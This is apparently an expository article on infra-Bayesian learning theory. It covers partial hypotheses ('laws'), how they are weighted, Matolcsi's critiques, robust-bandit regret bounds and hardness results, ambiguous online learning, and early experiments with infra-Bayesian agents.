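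Suppose the detailed prior has three models of a bit sequence, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first two print every bit twice but compute the odd-numbered bits by calculations too long for the learner to run. The third uses another long calculation but prints 1 in every tenth position. The learner can replace the first two models with the law that each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and give that law their combined weight of 3/4. The law that every tenth bit is 1 replaces the third model and keeps its weight of 1/4. If the true process is a fourth model that also prints every bit twice, the first law still holds.

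In Kosoy's construction, a law's weight is the total probability of the detailed hypotheses that it replaces. In the example with the levers, the weights cannot be the probabilities that the laws are true, because all three laws are true and the weights add up to 1.

The construction does not determine which coarsening to choose. Every hypothesis has many coarsenings, including the open law. If two laws are both true of a hypothesis, then so is their combination, which guarantees at least as much but may take more computation to use. There may therefore be no best tractable coarsening, only more informative ones for agents with more computing power. The choice also depends on the rewards, since an agent rewarded only for guessing the odd-numbered bits gains nothing from knowing that the even-numbered bits repeat them.

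In a discussion of how to set altruistic priorities, one commenter similarly doubted that the world being more complex than the agent settles which of the agent's judgements should remain indeterminate.

### Weights, or a worst case over laws

The reader of Gelb's post would have preferred a credal set of laws, with the agent minimizing its largest regret. Kosoy had already mentioned this option. She pointed out that a credal set of priors over laws includes both the average regret and the largest regret as special cases, and that her papers with Appel use only the largest regret. If the set contains every prior over the laws, the worst average regret equals the largest regret against any single law, so no weights have to be chosen.

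This works if the class limits how complex a law can be. Suppose instead that the class has a law for every finite string of binary actions. Under each law, entering its string unlocks a reward of 1 in every later round, nothing else gives a reward, and the agent can start again after a wrong string. A patient learner will eventually find any given string. But however patient it is, its regret against some of these laws is close to 1, because there are far too many long strings to try, as in the earlier example with strings of 30 actions.

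Giving less weight to complex laws allows the average regret to shrink even though the largest regret does not. Kosoy described the prior as a way to force the policy to have low regret against most hypotheses while making allowance for complex ones, which are naturally harder to learn. On this reading, a law's weight sets how much regret the agent tolerates against it, so a law with a hundredth of another's weight has a regret bound a hundred times as large. In a learnable class, this difference disappears in the limit. But if the first action can determine all later rewards, the choice of that action may depend on the weights, and later evidence comes too late to correct it.

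Pooling all the laws into one set would also remove the weights, but it would change what the agent aims for. If the set pools the lever 1 and lever 2 laws, Murphy can choose which of them to obey, and the agent can guarantee only about 0.5 per round. A policy that earns exactly 0.5 under either law is then optimal, even though the agent could earn 0.6 when the lever 2 law is true. Adding the open law to the pool reduces the guarantee to 0. Measuring regret against each law separately makes the agent aim for the highest value among the true laws rather than the lowest value in the class.

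Another reader suggested giving credal sets a different role in the definition of regret, but agreed after an objection that the proposal did not account for non-realizability. A definition that compares the learner with an agent that knows the exact environment would have the same problem. If the learner must guess bits produced by an unmodelled process, an agent that knows the process may be right every time, while the learner can be sure of being right only half the time. The learner's regret could then stay at 1/2 per round even if it learned everything it could.

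### How detailed the laws have to be

Matolcsi tested how well a modest class of laws protects against the failures of classical learners. A number is *square-free* if no square larger than 1 divides it. The square-free sequence has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere, so it begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. A classical learner can fail on this sequence if each of its models has finitely many hidden states.

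An infra-Bayesian learner can have the law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, while Murphy chooses the other bits. This law needs only finitely many states and leaves 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 of the positions free. About 0.61 of all positions are square-free, so the law covers most of the positions that are not square-free.

An example shows how this protects the learner. Suppose each observed 1 adds 2 to the agent's loss, action X adds nothing and action Y adds 1. The agent's actions do not affect the observations. If the agent always plays X, Murphy does most harm by showing a 1 at every free position, which gives a loss of 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 per round. The square-free sequence gives a loss of only 1.22. But if the agent played Y in every round of that sequence, the loss would be 2.22, so Murphy would choose it. A policy that responds to the square-free sequence this way therefore has a regret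 of at least 0.88 per round against the law, and a learner with low regret cannot follow such a policy.

The learner may still sometimes make the same mistake. Its guarantee allows a loss of 1.33, and the observations give a loss of 1.22, so it can play Y in almost 12% of the rounds without exceeding that limit. More detailed laws reduce this margin but need more states.

| Positions that must be 0 | States needed | Share of positions left free | Rounds in which the learner may still play Y |
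|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 0.750 | 28% |
| Multiples of 4 and 9 | 36 | 0.667 | 12% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 and 25 | 900 | 0.640 | 6% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 44,100 | 0.627 | 4% |

According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that an agent can represent a class of laws that contains a close enough law for every environment the agent is likely to meet. He left open whether such a class exists, and later wrote that the laws would probably have to be unfeasibly detailed.

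The guarantee covers only the total reward, not the particular bits that a law predicts. In another version of Matolcsi's example, the agent guesses each bit, and its law is that every fourth bit is 0. Murphy can foresee the guesses, so this law guarantees only that a quarter of them will be right. An agent that always guesses 1 on the square-free sequence is wrong about every fourth bit but right 61% of the time, which exceeds the guarantee. Matolcsi would have preferred a theorem that the agent learns to predict every fourth bit. Kosoy answered that overall success is what matters, and that a wrong guess about one bit might make other bits easier to guess.

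The choice of weights can also mislead an infra-Bayesian learner. Matolcsi returns to the Morse code messages that repeatedly promise a reward for playing Y. Suppose the prior favours laws that force Murphy to send such a message and then keep the promise, and gives hardly any weight to other laws that require messages. If Murphy were free to choose whether to send the messages, he could do more damage by showing bad observations instead. The agent therefore concludes that a law forces him to send them, and plays Y. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but Matolcsi notes that a simplicity prior might protect a classical learner too.

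### The hot stove

Infra-Bayesianism was meant to capture how a person can learn that a hot stove burns without understanding the rest of the world. Matolcsi tells a story in which this kind of learning fails. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything else. When the rain stops, it suspects that Murphy is trying to lure it into touching the stove. Then it finds a coin. The agent values the sunshine and the coin together more than an unburned hand, so they cannot be a trick. None of its laws explains why Murphy would be so generous, and it celebrates by touching the stove.

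Suppose a burn causes a loss of 1 and the agent's only law allows other events to cause a loss of up to 3 per day, so the guaranteed loss is 3 per day. If other events cause a loss of only 1 per day, the agent can burn its hand every day for a total daily loss of 2 and still do better than guaranteed. The same margin let the other learner play Y on the square-free sequence. Matolcsi admits the story is somewhat unfair, because the problem disappears if the agent has a law that explains most of the good events.

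One proposed remedy is a family of laws, one for each of many values of $c$, under which the stove burns and the average loss from everything else is at most $c$. The average is hard to define. If it is taken over windows of fixed length, an environment whose runs of good and bad events keep getting longer will eventually violate every such law that rules anything out.

An average over the agent's whole life would depend on how long the agent expects to live, or more exactly on its discount factor. Matolcsi shows why the definition of learning cannot allow this dependence. Suppose that under one law the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. An agent that lives for 1,000 rounds needs 500 burns to test this, and one that lives for a million rounds needs 500,000, so the test takes half the agent's life however patient it is. If the law fixed the number of burns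 at 500, the second agent could test it in 0.05% of its life.

In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Kosoy objected that the agent in the story may be exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances for no obvious reason. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already finished exploring the stove, and that good weather should not undo what it had learned. Kosoy granted that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but expected natural learning algorithms to touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile.

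Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement, that the learner's policy remain optimal when a little noise disturbs the true law, but found that this conflicts with having several true laws at once. In her example, a bad observation adds a loss of 1 and a good one adds none, while action *a* adds no loss and action *b* adds 0.1. If the agent knows nothing about the environment, the only policy that meets the requirement is always to play *a*. Yet a more detailed law might also be true, under which playing *b* after a good observation brings another good one instead of a bad one. Playing *b* then reduces the loss by 0.9 per round. She concluded tentatively that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

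### Weighting laws by description length

A simplicity prior needs a language for describing laws, so that each law's weight can decrease with the length of its shortest description. One option is to describe each law by a program that can query an oracle, a source of answers that stands for everything the law does not specify. The law is then the smallest closed convex set of environments containing everything the program could produce with any oracle. For instance, a short program that repeatedly reads a bit from the oracle and prints it twice describes the law that each even-numbered bit equals the one before it.

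Kosoy also proposed an infra-Bayesian logic, in which sentences describe laws directly. "And" takes the intersection of two sets of distributions, and "or" takes the smallest closed convex set containing both. If a sentence is true of several models, the agent can either exclude the sentence or combine all its models into one law, which is then as vague as the sentence.

Researchers working out the details found that a simple version of the logic works for finite sets, which is enough for many basic examples. They could not find a suitable interpretation for the full version, which includes statements about statements. One obstacle is that the result of "and" can jump even when the statements it joins change gradually. A quantity cannot be both exactly 0.499 and exactly 0.501, or both exactly 0.4999 and exactly 0.5001, so each pair of statements is contradictory. But both sequences of statements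 approach "exactly 0.5", which is consistent with itself. The researchers tried both allowing such jumps and redefining the sets to smooth them out, but each attempt broke another part of the logic. They did not know whether the difficulty was technical or reflected something deeper.

Even a working language for describing laws would leave some choice about which language to use, as with ordinary simplicity priors. A description that is short in one language may be long in another. If a 20-bit program translates between two languages, a law's weight can differ by a factor of about a million, and so can the resulting regret bound. For the Solomonoff mixture, the choice of language matters less in the limit, but the mixture is uncomputable, and its computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions.

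Matolcsi raises the same practical concern in his general review of the theory. An agent that can handle many situations needs many hypotheses, which make learning slow and may make the prior uncomputable, and he saw no clear evidence that using laws helps. Kosoy thought it natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists. In her view, a Solomonoff prior with limited computation almost qualifies. It fails only because certain problems are hard, and some variant of the prior might avoid that difficulty. She also took deep learning's success in many fields as a sign that simple algorithms can have broad abilities, probably for a mathematical reason.

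### Sets from frequencies

Observed frequencies might seem a less subjective source for the sets. In an online discussion with Kosoy, a reader suggested that infra-Bayesianism was broadly compatible with frequentism, which defines a probability as the limit of a frequency. Kosoy agreed, and noted that the frequency need not converge if the experiments are merely similar. Infra-Bayesianism, she said, can arguably replace the missing limit with the convex hull of the limit points, which are the values the frequency keeps coming close to.

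For the doubling runs of heads and tails, the set is the interval [1/3, 2/3]. It gives a correct lower bound on the long-run average gain of an agent that makes the same bet every time. If the agent always buys a ticket that costs 0.30 and pays 1 on heads, that average never drops below about 0.03 per toss.

But the interval depends on which events the agent counts. The share of tosses that repeat the previous face converges to 1, so an agent that counts repeats gets a single probability and can predict almost every toss. A finite record also cannot show where a frequency will settle or how widely it will keep fluctuating.

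A long-run frequency also cannot serve as a law by itself. Any finite history could continue with a long-run share of heads between 1/3 and 2/3. The distributions satisfying this condition therefore come arbitrarily close to every other distribution, and the smallest closed set containing them is the open law. The same problem arises if the hot-stove agent defines its average cost as a limit over an endless future.

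Kosoy regards infra-Bayesianism as a synthesis of frequentism and Bayesianism. It offers long-run guarantees like frequentism, but it also has priors like Bayesianism and can identify an optimal policy even when the class is not learnable and no such guarantee exists. She adds that dividing the prior into hypotheses differently can change a policy's regret but not its expected performance. The learner who gave equal weight to the 3/4 coin and the 1/4 coin had an expected regret of 1. If its only hypothesis were the mixture of the two, the same policy would still be optimal and have the same expected reward, but its regret would be 0.

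## Learning algorithms for partial hypotheses and what they guarantee

An agent with a class of laws still has to learn which of them it can rely on. Papers published between 2024 and 2026 work out how many rounds and how much computation this takes, mostly for agents that face the same choice repeatedly.

### Robust bandits

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* introduced a setting that later papers call the *robust bandit*. The learner repeatedly chooses among actions, or *arms*, and a law gives each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. Murphy first secretly picks the true law $\Lambda^*$ from the learner's class. In round $t$, the learner picks an arm $x_t$, and Murphy picks any distribution in $\Lambda^*(x_t)$. The learner then sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from this distribution and collects the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$. Murphy's choice of distribution may depend on the whole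 history, including $x_t$.

The true law's guaranteed value per round is

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in \Lambda^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

and the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Bigr].$$

Suppose there are two arms, and each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1. Under the true law, arm 1 gives 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, so $V^* = 0.5$. A learner that doesn't know this tries arm 2 for 20 rounds and then plays arm 1 for 80. If Murphy always picks the lowest probability, the learner's expected total reward is 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.5 = 46, and its regret is 50 − 46 = 4. If Murphy instead keeps arm 2 at 0.8 and arm 1 at 0.5, the expected total is 56 and the regret is −6, even though always playing arm 2 would have given an expected total of 80.

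The arm with the best guarantee earns at least $V^*$ per round on average, so the best arm in hindsight does too. The guaranteed value is therefore an easier benchmark than the best arm in hindsight, which is the usual benchmark when an adversary controls the rewards, and a learner that competes with the best arm in hindsight also competes with $V^*$. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a standard algorithm, Exp3, already does this for a finite number of arms. Exp3 adapts the exponential-weights method to a learner that sees only the results of its own choices, and with $K$ arms its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With two arms, the learner can therefore get the guarantee without representing any laws. Laws become useful when there are very many arms, or infinitely many, and the results from one arm give information about the others.

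### Laws given by linear equations

Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. An arm is a choice of how long each light stays red. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is higher when drivers spend less time waiting. A law fixes the expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total of leisure trips. It leaves open how residents divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

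Suppose the lights at each crossing run through a one-minute cycle. Murphy would send all the leisure drivers down the road with the longer red light, so the best guarantee comes from making the red lights on both leisure roads equally long. They should last 30 seconds if the third road carries half as many trips as the leisure roads together, and 20 seconds if it carries a quarter as many. The learner only needs to estimate this ratio. When there are infinitely many arms, methods that compete with the best arm in hindsight need the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way. That condition may fail here, because drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light passes some threshold.

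In Kosoy's general setting, the possible mean outcomes form a bounded convex set $D$. A law requires the mean outcome of each arm to satisfy linear equations whose coefficients depend on the arm and on an unknown parameter vector.

The equations must also satisfy a *transversality* condition, which requires their solutions to cross the edge of $D$ at an angle instead of grazing it. Suppose $D$ is a disc of radius 1 and the law confines the mean outcome to a straight line. If the line passes at a distance of 0.1 from the centre and the learner misestimates this distance by 0.01, the points where the line leaves the disc shift along it by only about 0.001. If the line passes at a distance of 0.98, close to the edge, the same error can shift them by about 0.06. Murphy's worst choice is often at one of these points, so a small error in estimating the law can cause a large error in estimating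 its guaranteed value.

Kosoy's learner is pessimistic about Murphy but optimistic about which law is true. It picks the law with the highest guaranteed value among those the data have not ruled out, and plays that law's best arm until the results can narrow the set substantially. If the average outcome fits the chosen law, the learner has received about that law's guaranteed value, which is at least $V^*$; otherwise, it can discard the law. Its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the regret per round. The constant grows as the angle in the transversality condition shrinks, and with the square of the number of parameters, but not with the number of arms. If a clear enough gap separates the laws, the regret grows only logarithmically with $T$.

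The restriction to equations excludes many of the laws discussed so far, such as "Lever 2 pays with probability at least 0.6", which is an inequality. If the learner observes only its reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward or leaves it unconstrained. Kosoy reports that simple robust bandits whose laws are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

### General laws and reinforcement learning

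Appel and Kosoy removed the restriction to linear equations in 2025. They measure how hard a class is to learn by its *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for complete models. When the learner has an estimate of what each arm does, some laws that would guarantee more reward may still be compatible with that estimate, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The coefficient is the largest shortfall from the guaranteed reward that the learner can suffer under such a law if it chooses its arms as well as possible. It is small if the learner can always find arms that either earn nearly as much as these laws would guarantee or provide evidence against the laws.

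Compatibility is asymmetric. An estimate that a lever pays with probability 0.7 is fully compatible with the law that it pays with probability at least 0.6, because no amount of data from such a lever could refute the law.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and the learner can estimate accurately enough, the learner's regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no learner achieves this. The exact rate is less certain. For example, when the coefficient is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, Appel and Kosoy's upper bound is about $T^{3/4}$, ignoring the contribution of estimation error, and their lower bound is about $T^{1/2}$.

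The estimates come from a prediction market similar to the one in Kosoy's 2017 paper, with one bettor for each law. The 2017 market could overestimate the reward forever, because each bettor bet only against forecasts outside its own credal set. Appel and Kosoy add a bettor who always bets that the reward will be lower than the market predicts. Like the others, this bettor cannot profit forever, so the total overestimate after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$.

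The market also limits the total error relative to a true law, measured by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard distance between distributions. For a class of $n$ laws, this total stays below $\ln(2n/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$. With 1,000 laws and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 12, no matter how long the run is. Appel and Kosoy note that a Bayesian learner with complete models has a similar bound.

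For linear laws, this method reduces the dependence on the number of parameters from the square to the first power. It also covers reinforcement learning in episodes, where the agent moves among $S$ states for $H$ steps, choosing from $A$ actions at each step, and then starts again. Each combination of state and action has a credal set for the reward and the next state. Appel and Kosoy treat the policy for a whole episode as one arm, and their regret after $T$ episodes is of order

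$$\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Apart from constants, logarithms and a difference in how the rewards are scaled, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds about $S^7 A$. For ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes.

The easier benchmark is essential in this setting. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of such problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Their algorithm avoids this obstacle but isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

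### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first such algorithm for a class of linear robust bandits. The arms form a Euclidean ball, as do the possible outcomes, and the reward is linear. A law consists of equations

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

that link the arm $x$ to the mean outcome $y$. The learner doesn't know the matrices $B$ and $C$ or the vector $d$.

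For example, let the arm be a number $x$ between −1 and 1, let the outcome be a point $(y_1, y_2)$ in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be $y_1 + y_2$. Under the true law, the mean of $y_1$ is $0.6x$ and Murphy chooses $y_2$. If the learner plays $x = 1$, then $y_1$ averages 0.6 and Murphy can push $y_2$ down to −0.8, so the worst-case expected reward is −0.2. At $x = 0$ the worst case is −1, and at $x = -1$ it is −1.4. The guaranteed value is therefore −0.2, and to achieve it the learner has to discover how $y_1$ depends on the arm but does not need to predict $y_2$.

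The vectors $(1, x, y)$ that satisfy the equations lie in a linear subspace. If the learner could observe mean outcomes exactly, it could build up this subspace one direction at a time. But the average of $n$ noisy outcomes is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner instead maintains an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has observed and thin in the others.

A simple version of the algorithm plays one arm throughout each block of $n$ rounds. It treats a mean outcome $y$ as possible for arm $x$ only if $(1, x, y)$ lies inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has no possible outcomes, the learner plays that arm to learn about it. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst possible outcome is best. Because the ellipsoid covers only what the learner has seen, this outcome tends to be better than the true worst case, so the choice is optimistic. If the block's average outcome falls outside the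 ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log n$ blocks can lead to one, and each of these may lose up to order $n$ in reward. In any other block, the learner had considered the average outcome possible, so the learner earned at least its optimistic worst case, and the regret is only about $\sqrt{n}$. The total is of order $n + T/\sqrt{n}$, and setting $n = T^{2/3}$ makes this about $T^{2/3}$. The learner may never discover the whole subspace, but it misses only directions that Murphy has not used.

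The improved version considers every outcome in the ball but adds a penalty for those outside the ellipsoid. It plays the arm with the highest score

$$U(x) = \min_{y \in D}\,\bigl[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\,p(x,y)\,\bigr],$$

where $p(x,y)$ grows as $(1,x,y)$ moves away from the ellipsoid's centre. The learner ends a block as soon as the average outcome so far, weighted by the number of observations, is surprising enough. A very surprising arm may therefore take up only a few rounds. Each block loses about $\lambda$, plus about $1/\lambda$ per round, and there are only about $\log T$ blocks. With $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, the two rates are 10,000 and 1,000. No learner can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement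 from $T^{2/3}$ to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

To choose an arm, the learner must maximize a score that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a single maximization with six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension. Daniel Bienstock proved that a computer can solve such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

### Small changes that make learning intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also show how little room there is to generalize this result.

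| Arms | Outcomes | How outcomes enter the equations | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Same coefficients for every arm | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Same coefficients for every arm | Yes, using Exp3 on the corners |
| Ball | Simplex | Same coefficients for every arm | NP-hard |
| Cube or other polytope | Ball | Same coefficients for every arm | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Coefficients vary linearly with the arm | NP-hard |

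In the NP-hard cases, a polynomial-time learner whose regret grew at most as fast as $T^{1-\epsilon}$, for some $\epsilon > 0$, would give efficient randomized algorithms for every problem in NP. The third row is the most troubling for partial hypotheses. A simplex is the set of all distributions over a finite list of outcomes, so this row includes laws that impose linear equations on the probabilities of finitely many events.

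The proof for the cube uses MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. For any network, each arm assigns every point a number from −1 to 1. The law fixes one outcome coordinate for each link, in proportion to the difference between the numbers at its two ends. One further coordinate is free and determines the reward. Murphy makes it as low as the ball allows, and the larger the other coordinates are, the less he can lower it. The best arm therefore maximizes the sum of the squared differences, and some corner of the cube, where every point has the value −1 or 1, achieves this maximum. Finding such a corner solves MAX-CUT, because the points with value −1 form one group and those with value 1 form the other.

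In this example, the learner would face an intractable problem even if it knew the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm is trivial once the law is known, but learning is hard. Each arm is a group of $k$ points, and each law specifies one group and guarantees that every pair of points in it is linked. The best arm under a law is the group it specifies. In every round, Murphy shows the learner the whole network, which stays the same, and the reward is the share of pairs in the chosen group that are linked. The learner sees everything relevant from the first round, but to keep its regret low it must find a fully linked group of $k$ points, which is also NP-hard.

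### The true law must still be in the class

These regret bounds all assume that the learner's class contains a true law, so they weaken the realizability assumption but do not remove it. Kosoy and Pathak's class always contains one, because when all the coefficients are zero, the equations allow any mean outcome in the ball. But this law guarantees very little. In the disc example, it would let Murphy choose both coordinates, and the guaranteed value would fall from −0.2 to about −1.41.

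A law that is only nearly true gives no guarantee of its own. If the mean of $y_1$ were $0.6x + 0.01x^2$, the linear law would be false, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a reward close to −0.2. Widening the law to allow an error of 0.01 would make it true again, but the widened law would be an inequality and so fall outside the linear class. Appel and Kosoy's theory permits widened laws, which they use to cover an infinite class with a finite number of laws, but they provide no efficient algorithm.

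### Predicting sets of labels

The bandit results guarantee total reward, not correct predictions. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied prediction directly, with sets of labels instead of sets of distributions. A hypothesis $h$ gives each instance $x$ a set of allowed labels. For instance, the syntax of the programming language Python requires a second equals sign if a file begins with "2=", but allows many different symbols after "2==". The learner predicts a set $\alpha$, then sees one label $y$. Its prediction is correct if

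$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x),$$

where $h^*$ is the true hypothesis. The learner is overconfident if it excludes the label that occurs, and underconfident if it includes a label that the true hypothesis forbids. This is close to the theorem Matolcsi wanted. If a law makes every fourth bit 0, a learner makes a mistake whenever it treats a 1 as possible in one of those positions.

Kosoy proves that for a finite set of labels, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in $N$ rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, or equals $N$, depending on the class.

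The $\sqrt{N}$ case arises because the learner never sees the whole set of allowed labels. Suppose the instances are whole numbers, and hypothesis $k$ allows only the label 1 for the number $k$ but both 0 and 1 for every other number. If a number keeps receiving the label 1, it may be $k$, or Murphy may not have used 0 yet. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner can predict both labels for a number until it has received 100 ones and no zeros, and then predict only 1 until a 0 appears. This learner is underconfident at most 100 times. It also makes at most 99 overconfident mistakes, because each one takes more than 100 rounds. Any deterministic learner errs at least 100 times in the worst case. If the learner saw the full set of allowed labels after each round, it could make only one mistake.

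Learning partial hypotheses can also require many mistakes when the class is finite. The learner that followed the majority of 1,000 strategies made fewer than ten mistakes if one strategy was always right. With 1,000 hypotheses of the kind just described, Murphy can force 999 mistakes within a million rounds.

Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran study a related kind of incomplete hypothesis in their theory of *partial concept classes*, where a hypothesis may be undefined on some instances. Kosoy explains that those instances cannot occur if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis therefore allows no label for them, whereas a partial hypothesis that makes no prediction about an instance allows every label.

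In *list learning*, the learner may name several labels and succeeds if the right one is among them. The number of labels is capped so that the learner can't succeed by naming them all. Kosoy's criterion needs no cap because it penalizes labels that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy and Pathak find a closer parallel in a 2026 paper by Alireza Pour, Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David. In that paper, the learner names one label and competes with an agent that knows the set of allowed labels but not which one the adversary will choose.

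### The first experiments

The May 2026 experiments by Aryal and colleagues test the infra-Bayesian decision and update rules, not these learning algorithms. Their agent stores only the corners of its sets, which is enough to find every worst case. It always takes the action with the best worst-case value and never explores deliberately.

The test with a lever that might lose 1,000 compared the infra-Bayesian agent with two Bayesian agents, one that always chose the action with the highest expected reward and one that used Thompson sampling. When nearly all worlds were risky but both Bayesian agents assumed that few were, the extra exploration from Thompson sampling hardly helped. Median regret was about 595 with Thompson sampling and about 610 without it. The large loss occurred in about 65% of the Bayesian agents' runs, compared with 4% of the infra-Bayesian agent's. At the 95th percentile,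 regret was 144 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 960 for the Bayesian agent that maximized expected reward.

When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times at an average loss of 0.4 per pull. The runs appear to have lasted 100 rounds. By avoiding the better lever, the agent missed evidence that could have shown which kind of world it was in.

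In the test where an unknown process picked each lever's probability from an interval, the baselines were Bayesian agents certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed combinations would have chosen the same lever as their agent. The test therefore shows that some priors do worse than the maxmin rule, but not that a sensible prior would.

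Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed whether the agent will take one box or two. In their version, a transparent box holds 1 dollar, and an opaque box holds 10 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and any method that correctly calculates the average reward of each policy would choose the same way.

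All these problems are small, with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds $T$, much faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ growth that the theory shows is possible for robust bandits.
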